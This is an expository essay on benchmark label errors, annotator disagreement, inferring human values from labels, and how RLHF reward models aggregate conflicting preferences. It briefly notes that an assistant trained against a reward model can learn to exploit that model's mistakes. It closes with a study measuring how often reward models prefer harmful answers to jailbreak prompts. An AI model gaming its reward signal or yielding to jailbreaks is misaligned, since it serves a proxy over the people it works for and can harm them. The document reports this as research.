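Many disagreements do come from mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of nine widely used test sets, found answer keys that calculate percentage growth or depreciation as if the amount changed by the same sum each time. A $20,000 car that loses 10% of its value every year is worth $16,200 after two years, not $16,000, regardless of anyone's personal values. Careful people who check such questions separately tend to reach the same answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections with another team's on 100 high school mathematics questions. The two sets of corrections differed on one question, where an expert on the other team had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

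*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known search for wrong labels. It covered ten datasets and used a method called confident learning. A model first gives each example a probability for every category, without having trained on that example's label. Each category's threshold is the average probability the model gives it on examples that carry its label. If photographs labeled "dog" average 0.8 for "dog", a photograph labeled "cat" that gets 0.85 for "dog" is probably mislabeled. The method estimates the number of errors by counting these cases, then flags that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

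Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged example, or at each one in a sample for the two largest datasets. They chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

| Dataset | Source of the recorded label | Estimated errors |
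|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Digit the writer was asked to copy | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Search term, checked by people | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | Search term, checked by people | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | Search term, checked by people | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Search term, checked by people | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | Word the player was asked to draw | 10.12% |
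| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | Newsgroup where the post appeared | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Reviewer's own score | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Customer's own star rating | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | Majority of three raters | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, which Northcutt and colleagues consider a lower bound because people checked only flagged examples. Experts later rejected the labels on 16% of the unflagged ImageNet pictures they checked, which would raise ImageNet's total to nearly 20%. But in more than half of those cases, they thought both the recorded label and the alternative fit the picture. Volkov and colleagues don't count such labels as errors, and their figure was about 12%.

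These totals also include a lot of disagreement. A majority of workers chose the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet labels they rejected, and for 173 of the 725 rejected labels on IMDB film reviews. They reached no majority on the other 552 IMDB labels. The IMDB labels come from the reviewers' own scores, so a label that strangers reject may still be right about what the reviewer thought, as with the hotel guests' scores.

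Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels change which model looks best. Correcting the whole ImageNet test set hardly changed the ranking of 34 models, but the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 pictures with a clear replacement label. NASNet-large ranked first on these pictures' original labels and 29th on the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected test set if the share of such pictures rose from about 3% to 9%.

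Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning the systematic mistakes in a dataset, though they leave the cause open. The selection of pictures may also have exaggerated the effect, because a ResNet-50 proposed the replacement labels and ResNet-18 has a similar design.

More recent audits find the same problem in other datasets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of the labels in a collection of scanned documents are wrong. A model with a published score of 98.8% must therefore reproduce most of the mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a test in which AI agents turn questions into database queries. The accuracy of 16 agents then changed by −7% to 31% in relative terms, and their ranking changed considerably.

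Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models match the recorded answer less often than weaker ones. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. A language model that weighed the judgments of several others judged the recorded answer wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. Further down the list, they found more questions without a single best answer.

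Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows how hard it is to tell labeling errors from disagreement by looking at models' failures. Among ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. Guo then ran a similar test on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each, and counted a question as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. Of all the questions, 19% were disputed, compared with 66% of those that six models all failed. A curve fitted to wrong labels in ImageNet predicted the share of disputed questions to within 1.6 percentage points on average. A dataset builder who deletes or "corrects" whatever good models get wrong may therefore be removing mistakes in one dataset and minority opinions in another.

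### From labels to what people want

A value learner that observes people's behavior also has to infer something hidden, their values, from unreliable evidence, because people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether perfect knowledge of someone's behavior would be enough to infer their preferences.

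They describe a person by two parts. The reward function R says how much the person wants each outcome of an action, and the planner p turns those wants into behavior, with all the person's skill and biases. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation, so

p(R) = π.

The observer knows a person's policy π completely and has to recover the planner p and reward function R behind it. A shopper who always buys the cheapest kettle may want to save money and be good at it. She may want to spend as much as possible and always choose the worst way to do so. Or she may want nothing at all and buy cheap kettles out of habit. She would buy the same kettle in every shop in all three cases, so watching more shopping trips won't show which is true. In general, any reward function fits any behavior if the planner can be anything, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward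 is.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the person's behavior also yields the policy π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Trivial pairs are about as simple as possible, because they can be built from π with very little extra code. For instance, R can give 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. A believable pair probably needs more code, since it would have to include, say, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

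Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior also can't distinguish their wants from the exact opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A machine that relies on observation alone therefore can't rule out reward functions under which its own actions would be disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs what they call normative assumptions, such as beliefs about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

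Labeling is closely analogous, with the true label corresponding to the reward function, the error table to the planner, and the annotators' answers to the behavior. The Dawid–Skene model also has a version of the reversed shopper. If we swap the two true labels for all ten comments and adjust the error tables to match, the recorded answers are exactly as probable as before, although the annotators in the majority are now wrong every time. According to *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016), several papers exclude this possibility by assuming that annotators are, on average, better than chance. This assumption is sensible, but it can't be inferred from the answers.

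Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, while Dawid and Skene severely restrict the mistakes annotators can make. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that, with those restrictions, three annotators who label enough of the same items are sufficient to determine everything except that swap, provided their answers depend on the true labels in the right way. If the model allowed any pattern of mistakes, any set of true labels would fit. Similarly, a researcher who assumes enough about how people plan can infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions and plenty of data will be enough. This leaves room for the middle claim, that values can be recovered from labels, but only with help from outside the labels.

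That help is available for many labels. A builder can mix in arithmetic problems with known answers, or trace a photograph of a snake to a biologist, and measure how often each annotator is wrong. Nobody has an answer key for what a person wants. Even the obvious substitute, the person's own considered opinion, is one more report, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. The four comments with the reclaimed slur are an intermediate case. Finding out who wrote them might expose a factual mistake by one side. If it doesn't, someone still has to decide whether the two dissenters are wrong or have a different standard, and asking fifty more people the same question won't settle that.

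## When does disagreement show that people hold different values?

Two people who keep giving different labels to the same comment may hold different values, or they may have read the comment or the instructions differently. Many researchers now want to keep such disagreement in their data, but keeping it doesn't make it evidence about values.

### From error to human label variation

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption that every example has one correct label. They traced disagreement to three sources, which *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists as an unclear task, an ambiguous input and the annotator's attitude. For example, annotators may disagree about whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." is a place or an organization if the guidelines don't mention cities that stand for governments. On this view, researchers should explain a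 disagreement before deciding whether to remove it.

Annotators also disagree about subjects less sensitive than hate speech. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Many researchers had considered this task objective, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data, as Plank reports in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022).

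Plank's paper introduced the term "human label variation" and separated it from errors such as slips of attention. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers can't all be right. Suppose somebody asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent." One annotator may take this as a yes and another as a no, and both readings are reasonable. Plank also asked researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to stop testing models only against a single correct answer.

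Most recently, in October 2025, Xu, Santosh and Plank argued in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that researchers should preserve label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. They argue that this variation embodies the plurality of human values. They focus mainly on people's preferences between AI answers, and cite an analysis of two datasets of such preferences in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than 25% of those disagreements came from pure error.

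This argument needs more than label variation to show that people hold different values. Xu and colleagues count both ambiguity and subjectivity as label variation, but two people who interpret the remark about the agent differently may still hold the same values. Even when error has been ruled out, a disagreement can have several explanations.

### Which evidence points to which source?

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five problems: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that are too vague, examples that contain too little information, questions that depend on the annotator's values or beliefs, and the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system answering a question about human preferences. Each problem needs a different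 remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay for it. The tasks were probably ambiguous or impossible, in which case replacing the annotators would not have helped.

If a person's answers change at random when researchers ask again later, the person has no stable view to explain. Yet only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report checking for this, according to a count that Harvey and colleagues cite.

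Stable differences can still have little to do with values. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. The researchers removed as much of the sentences' content as they could, then used a classifier to identify the annotator from the label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% of the time from an average of 50, compared with 25% by chance. But the annotators were recognizable partly because of how they write. One wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words like "might" and chose "neutral" most often.

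An annotator's stable habit can even be not answering. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Much of this person's apparent disagreement with the others came from the missing labels.

If a disagreement comes from the example itself, more information about the example should help resolve it. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined disagreements about how neighboring passages relate, such as whether the later one adds detail or makes a separate point. It attributed 31% of the disagreements to inherent ambiguity and others to missing context, since workers saw only a sentence or two on either side. If workers still disagreed after seeing the rest of the chapter, and each side could understand the other's reading, the text would probably be ambiguous.

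Researchers can also check whether disagreement depends more on the examples or on the annotators. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 34% of the variation in scores, and differences between annotators for about 1%. The 34% is not all disagreement, because annotators may agree that some questions deserve low scores. The 1% shows that hardly any annotator was consistently stricter than the rest. Annotators could still hold different values, since someone who is strict about slurs and relaxed about swearing may have an ordinary average score.

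To check whether unclear instructions caused a disagreement, researchers can clarify them and measure agreement again. But higher agreement doesn't prove that the instructions were the cause, because detailed guidelines can also get people with different values to apply the same rule, as they probably did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. A better test is to clarify the terms while still asking annotators for their own opinions. Researchers can also ask annotators which rule they thought they were applying.

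*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes revising the guidelines after a pilot with about 50 examples. Five people then labeled each example, and all five gave different answers only about 1% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement. But an unclear rule often has just two or three plausible readings, so it would split annotators into two or three groups rather than produce five different answers.

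To show that people disagree because they hold different values, researchers need to do more than rule out other explanations. They need to measure the values separately from the labels, predict which examples those values should affect, and find the disagreement on those examples.

### Beliefs about race and ratings of toxicity

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues came close to this design in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). They recruited 641 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, 85% of them White and 13% Black. Everyone rated the same 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearing that didn't refer to any group. Participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

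The table shows how their answers correlated with their average ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
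| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

The annotators' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59), but the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

People who scored high on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist but the posts in African American English slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09. General leniency can't explain both results. Traditionalism correlated at 0.25 with finding the swearing offensive.

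Sap and colleagues repeated the study in a form closer to ordinary labeling, with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Six people rated each post, and single questions replaced the full questionnaires. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the associations were weak. Conservative annotators gave posts containing a reclaimed slur significantly higher ratings for racism. Disagreement about reclaimed slurs is therefore partly predictable from politics, but the result doesn't show whether conservatives knew how the word was being used.

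Some of these measures partly reflect beliefs about facts, such as the belief that hate speech causes harm or, in the scale for racist beliefs, the denial that racial inequality exists. That scale also resembles some of the posts. One post said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", so participants who agreed with similar statements in the questionnaire were answering much the same question twice. Altruism and support for free speech are closer to values, and their correlations are still substantial.

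The middle claim, that someone could recover values from labels, requires using these correlations in reverse, to predict people's values from their ratings. Squaring −0.57 gives 0.32, so ratings of five posts could account for about a third of the variation between people on the racism scale, which is a lot for so few answers. But the researchers had chosen the posts to bring out this difference, and they needed the questionnaire to find out what the ratings meant.

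### A hundred opinions on each conversation

Most datasets have too few labels per example to show how groups differ. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater had judged the conversation "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 raters' judgments of every conversation.

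In one conversation, someone told a chatbot that they were going to look for "the lynching tree", and it cheerfully answered that it would be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the other eight were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

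Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to references to lynching. This is plausible, but the ratings don't show how the difference arose. Some White raters may have applied the same standard but missed the reference. Others may have understood it and applied a different standard, thinking that a foolish answer was not a dangerous one.

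Race by itself did not clearly predict ratings across all the conversations that Homan and colleagues analyzed, which included 990 from another part of the dataset. Combinations of race and gender predicted them better. In their basic model, factors such as race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection together account for about 28% of the variation. The round of data collection made the largest difference, so 28% is not an estimate of the effect of demographics.

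The dataset also contains a safety expert's label for each of the 350 conversations. The expert disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them, and in nearly all of those the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts came from the team that writes the guidelines for raters, so they may have cared more about the risks or known the rules better.

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from carelessness and poor task design. To decide whom to remove, Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then checked their answers by hand. This can catch raters who aren't reading, but it also casts suspicion on people who sincerely disagree.

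### How much do annotators' traits explain?

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in labels annotators' traits explain, separately from differences between the texts. Seven of their ten datasets recorded only basic traits such as age and gender. In those, the traits explained between 0.5% and 9.7% of the variation, and about 24% to 71% remained unexplained by either the traits or the texts. The other three datasets also recorded attitudes, and there the traits and attitudes together explained at most 10.6%.

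| What people judged | Explained by traits | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues' posts) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues' comments) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |

By comparison, demographics, attitudes and behavior together explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

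Traits explain only 4.5% of the variation in Sap and colleagues' data, although racist beliefs alone accounted for about a third in their smaller set of posts. The two figures measure different things. The larger one comes from each person's average rating of five similar posts, which reduces random variation, while the smaller one comes from single ratings of all kinds of posts. Hu and Collier's model also gives each trait the same effect on every text, so if a belief lowers ratings of anti-Black posts and raises ratings of African American English, the two effects partly cancel out.

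Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, therefore looked for annotator traits that matter only for certain texts. They analyzed four datasets of harmful language with a method that shrinks small or uncertain effects toward zero. In two of the datasets, no trait had a clear effect by itself. In another, with 4,309 annotators from several countries, they randomly divided the annotators into two equal groups and analyzed each separately. One trait had an effect by itself in both groups, and it was a moral value, the importance people place on protecting the vulnerable. About half of all the effects appeared in both groups.

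In the fourth dataset, the consistent predictors of toxicity ratings were whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment they were rating and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers predict the ratings well, but they are so similar to the rating itself that they explain little about why annotators gave it.

Maurer and colleagues also found a misleading effect. Hindu annotators seemed to give lower hate speech ratings to posts with many slang words and misspellings. On inspection, the researchers found that more Hindu annotators happened to have received posts of this kind that they tended to rate as not hateful. Someone who saw only the statistics might have mistaken this for a cultural difference.

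Demographics are a poor substitute for asking people about their values. Even for the conversation about the lynching tree, where the gap between groups is unusually large, someone who guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "safe" for every White rater would be wrong about a third of the raters. The unexplained variation could reflect unmeasured values, as well as moods, misreadings and careless clicks.

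### Keeping the disagreement in the model

A developer who doesn't want to discard minority answers can train a model on the proportion of annotators who gave each one. This is called a soft label. If three of five annotators call a comment offensive, its soft label is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". With p as the model's probability for "offensive", the loss becomes

−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

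When 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose the other, a model trained on all their labels has the lowest average cross-entropy loss, 0.67, if it gives the majority label a probability of 0.6. Raising that probability to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.98. If the model were trained only on the majority label, the loss would be lower at 0.9 (0.11) than at 0.6 (0.51).

The soft label doesn't record who disagreed or why. Two comments may both get 60% even when different people object to each, or when one offends most people and the other is just hard to understand. Plank also points out that most papers on such methods still test their models against a single correct label.

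Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept each annotator's labels separate. Their model passes each text through shared layers, then through a small output layer for each annotator. The shared layers learn from everyone's labels, while each output layer learns only from its own annotator's labels. The model can then predict how every annotator would label a new text, and a developer can count the predicted votes.

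Majority voting can give a model contradictory labels even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose the same phrase appears in two posts, each labeled by a different group of annotators. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second group don't, one post is labeled offensive and the other isn't.

Davani and colleagues tested the approach on hate speech labels from 18 annotators and on labels for six emotions from 82 annotators. On all seven tasks, it predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained directly on majority labels. The spread of its predicted votes also matched real disagreement among annotators better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, so it could help a website decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

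The hate speech annotators had labeled about 4,800 posts each on average, but many datasets have far fewer labels per person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains on the groups' labels. This worked better than training on majority labels or training a separate model for each annotator. Even a perfect model would only predict the labels a person or group will give. Those predictions preserve the evidence a researcher would need to study their values, but the researcher would still have to interpret it.

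### Who sits on the jury?

A website that can predict everyone's vote must still decide whose votes should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer specify this. The developer might ask for a jury of twelve with equal numbers of men and women, or reserve seats for people whom a type of comment often targets. The system draws many juries of annotators who fit the description, predicts how each annotator would judge a new comment, and combines the juries' results. It models individuals because members of a group don't all think alike.

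The ratings of the lynching tree conversation show how much the composition can matter. Suppose a jury has eight White and four Black members, drawn at random from the raters, and a verdict of "unsafe" requires more than half the votes, averaged over many juries. The expected number of votes for "unsafe" is

8 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.70 ≈ 5.7 out of 12,

so the verdict is not "unsafe". With six White and six Black members, it becomes

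6 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.70 ≈ 6.4 out of 12,

and the verdict changes, although no rater has changed their mind. Both results are close, so many individual juries would decide differently from the average. Gordon and colleagues' system shows developers how often this happens, and can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications. The study's model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

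Someone still has to choose the jury, and the annotators' labels can't determine who deserves a seat. A developer who wants a particular verdict could look for a jury that delivers it, and the tool for finding the smallest change to the jury that reverses a verdict would make this easier. The jury can also include only people in the dataset, so a group that supplied no annotators can't get a seat.

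Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary training already involves such a choice, but leaves it implicit. A majority vote reflects the views of whoever happened to take the labeling job, in whatever proportions they signed up. With jury learning, the developer has to specify who is on the jury and can see what a different jury would have decided. This is an improvement, though outsiders can see the choice only if the developer publishes it. Xu and colleagues suggest also recording the dissenting views next to the decision, as courts do when judges disagree. Someone whose comment a website deleted could then see who was on the jury and what the minority thought, and could argue that the website should have chosen a different jury.

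## What changes when the labels are preferences between AI answers?

Developers of AI assistants also have to combine the judgments of people who disagree. In RLHF, an annotator typically reads two AI answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices, then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. These labels look closer to value learning than labels like "cat" or "offensive" because they record a choice between two options and help determine how a system behaves, but the reward model itself is an ordinary classifier.

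### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model that returns a score for a whole answer instead of predicting the next word. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one made by adding a classification layer to a version of Llama 3.

Training connects the scores to people's choices through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

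P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

The kettle classifier would need only a small change to work this way. It would add up its word numbers for each of two answers, subtract one sum from the other, and convert the difference into a probability. The loss would still be −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With two categories, here "A is better" and "B is better", this loss is called binary cross-entropy.

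Suppose 70% of the choices between two answers go to A. As with any soft label, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A that same probability, so training pushes the scores toward a gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The gap between the scores for A and B is the same whether every annotator picks A 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. The scores could describe every annotator in the first case, but they describe none in the second. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the term "mythical user" for the person such scores describe.

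### What the annotators are comparing

Unlike ordinary labels, preference labels come with a rule for inferring value, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people tend to choose the answer with the higher value. This is a step toward Dewey's value learner, but the formula assigns value to the text of an answer, not to what happens after someone reads it.

The items being labeled also differ. ImageNet's photographs existed before anyone trained a classifier on them, whereas the answers in preference data usually come from the assistant being trained or from similar models. As the assistant changes, it writes answers unlike any the annotators compared. Training also pushes it toward answers that the reward model scores highly, so it can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

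Annotators choose the answer they prefer, but they often follow instructions about what to prefer. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that companies agree on detailed instructions with their data vendors and rarely publish them. OpenAI did publish its guidance for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, which included pages of advice on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

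Some preference pairs can be labeled without an annotator. Lambert describes developers who automatically mark a correct solution to a math problem as preferred over an incorrect one, or use a program to check whether an answer is all in lowercase as the user asked. These labels have the same form as a person's choice between two poems, but they record facts about the answers.

The format of the question also affects what the labels can show. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale without a tie, while a public site for comparing chatbots used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers usually reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that five-point scales reduced a model's toxicity about 22% more than binary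 ones, and that preserving disagreement between raters reduced it about 53% more than majority voting.

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better, as in the two datasets that Xu and colleagues discuss. Two annotators can often disagree even when a clear majority prefers one answer. If 70% of people always choose answer A and 30% always choose answer B, two people picked at random will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

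*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher figure, but it measures agreement on which human value a text expresses. Five researchers named the value expressed in each of a set of texts from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. After several rounds of discussion and practice, their agreement on 200 texts, corrected for chance, was 0.85. They then labeled 6,501 texts and trained a classifier to label texts in three datasets. Values related to seeking information and knowledge were the most common, while justice, rights and well-being were among the rarest.

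Obi and colleagues' results describe what the conversations are about, so they don't support the middle claim, that values can be recovered from labels. The researchers classified both the chosen and the rejected answers in HH-RLHF, and in another dataset they used the first answer to each question, whether or not annotators had preferred it. To find out what the annotators valued, they would have had to compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

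### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by one unit of benefit and 40% prefer answer B by five. If everyone always picks their favorite, A gets 60% of the choices and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of A. But the average benefit favors B by

0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

The labels would be identical if the 60% preferred A by five units and the 40% preferred B by one. A's average benefit would then be 2.6 units higher than B's. More annotators wouldn't help, because the labels record only which answer each person picked.

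People who waver between answers reveal something about how strongly they prefer one. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values. Someone who prefers A by one unit picks it 73% of the time, while someone who prefers B by five picks B more than 99% of the time. Answer A then gets about 44% of all choices, so the labels favor B, which also has the higher average benefit. The labels reflect strength of preference less well when everyone's preference is strong, as the second row of the table shows.

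| 60% prefer A by | 40% prefer B by | Average benefit | Score gap if nobody wavers | Score gap if people waver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | B by 1.4 | A by 0.41 | B by 0.24 |
| 3 | 8 | B by 1.4 | A by 0.41 | A by 0.29 |

Someone who prefers A by three units already picks it 95% of the time, so caring even more would hardly change their choices.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce average benefit in the worst case. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, then every method of combining the comparisons gives some populations less than 40% of the best achievable average benefit, even with unlimited data. When people choose very consistently, the worst case for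 RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for the best possible method. These worst-case bounds don't show how much benefit is lost with real assistants.

One could object that nobody knows how to compare one person's five units with another person's one. If such comparisons make no sense, neither does the average benefit, and a majority vote may be the fairer rule. Giving extra weight to strong preferences also lets a few people with extreme views outweigh everyone else. Still, some differences in stakes are hard to dismiss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less.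 This saves the majority a little reading but may leave a poorer student unaware that she can afford college.

### How training merges hidden groups

The reward model's input in this example doesn't show which users have low incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the annotator was following. They proved that Bradley–Terry training combines choices made in different hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it.

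Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and another 40 rank them B, C, A. If an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, the totals are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C. B wins, although 60% of annotators prefer A to both other answers.

A reward model gives the same result if the annotators compare every pair equally often. It has only one score per answer, so it can't match all three percentages. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so B, which has the most wins, gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of people would choose B over A, although 60% of the annotators' choices between the two favored A.

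*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The result is less clearly bad here, because A is the last choice of 40 people and B is nobody's last choice, so B may well be the better compromise. But a ranking is a poor measure of how much someone cares. If C is nearly as good as B, the second group's low ranking of A could reflect a serious objection to A or a tiny difference among three good answers. The winner also depends on which answers the developer includes, since A would win by 60 to 40 without C.

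Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B would drop to 80 points and C would rise to 100, so A would win with 120. Paid annotators probably have little reason to do this, and they would need to know roughly how others were voting. People who rate answers on a political topic they care about might have both the motive and the knowledge.

Borda count doesn't always distort the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except in some unusual cases, the scores rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Random slips in judgment might meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because income matters much more for some answers than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits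 from comparisons alone. For preference labels, the middle claim therefore needs either an assumption about how people differ or another kind of data.

Researchers tested the effect of hidden context using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators picked the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer for the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset, then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

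| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the model gave each answer a range of possible scores, and the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that looks good by one standard and terrible by the other then ranks low. This choice mattered, because when they used the same model's average scores, the harmful answer ranked higher 32.1% of the time.

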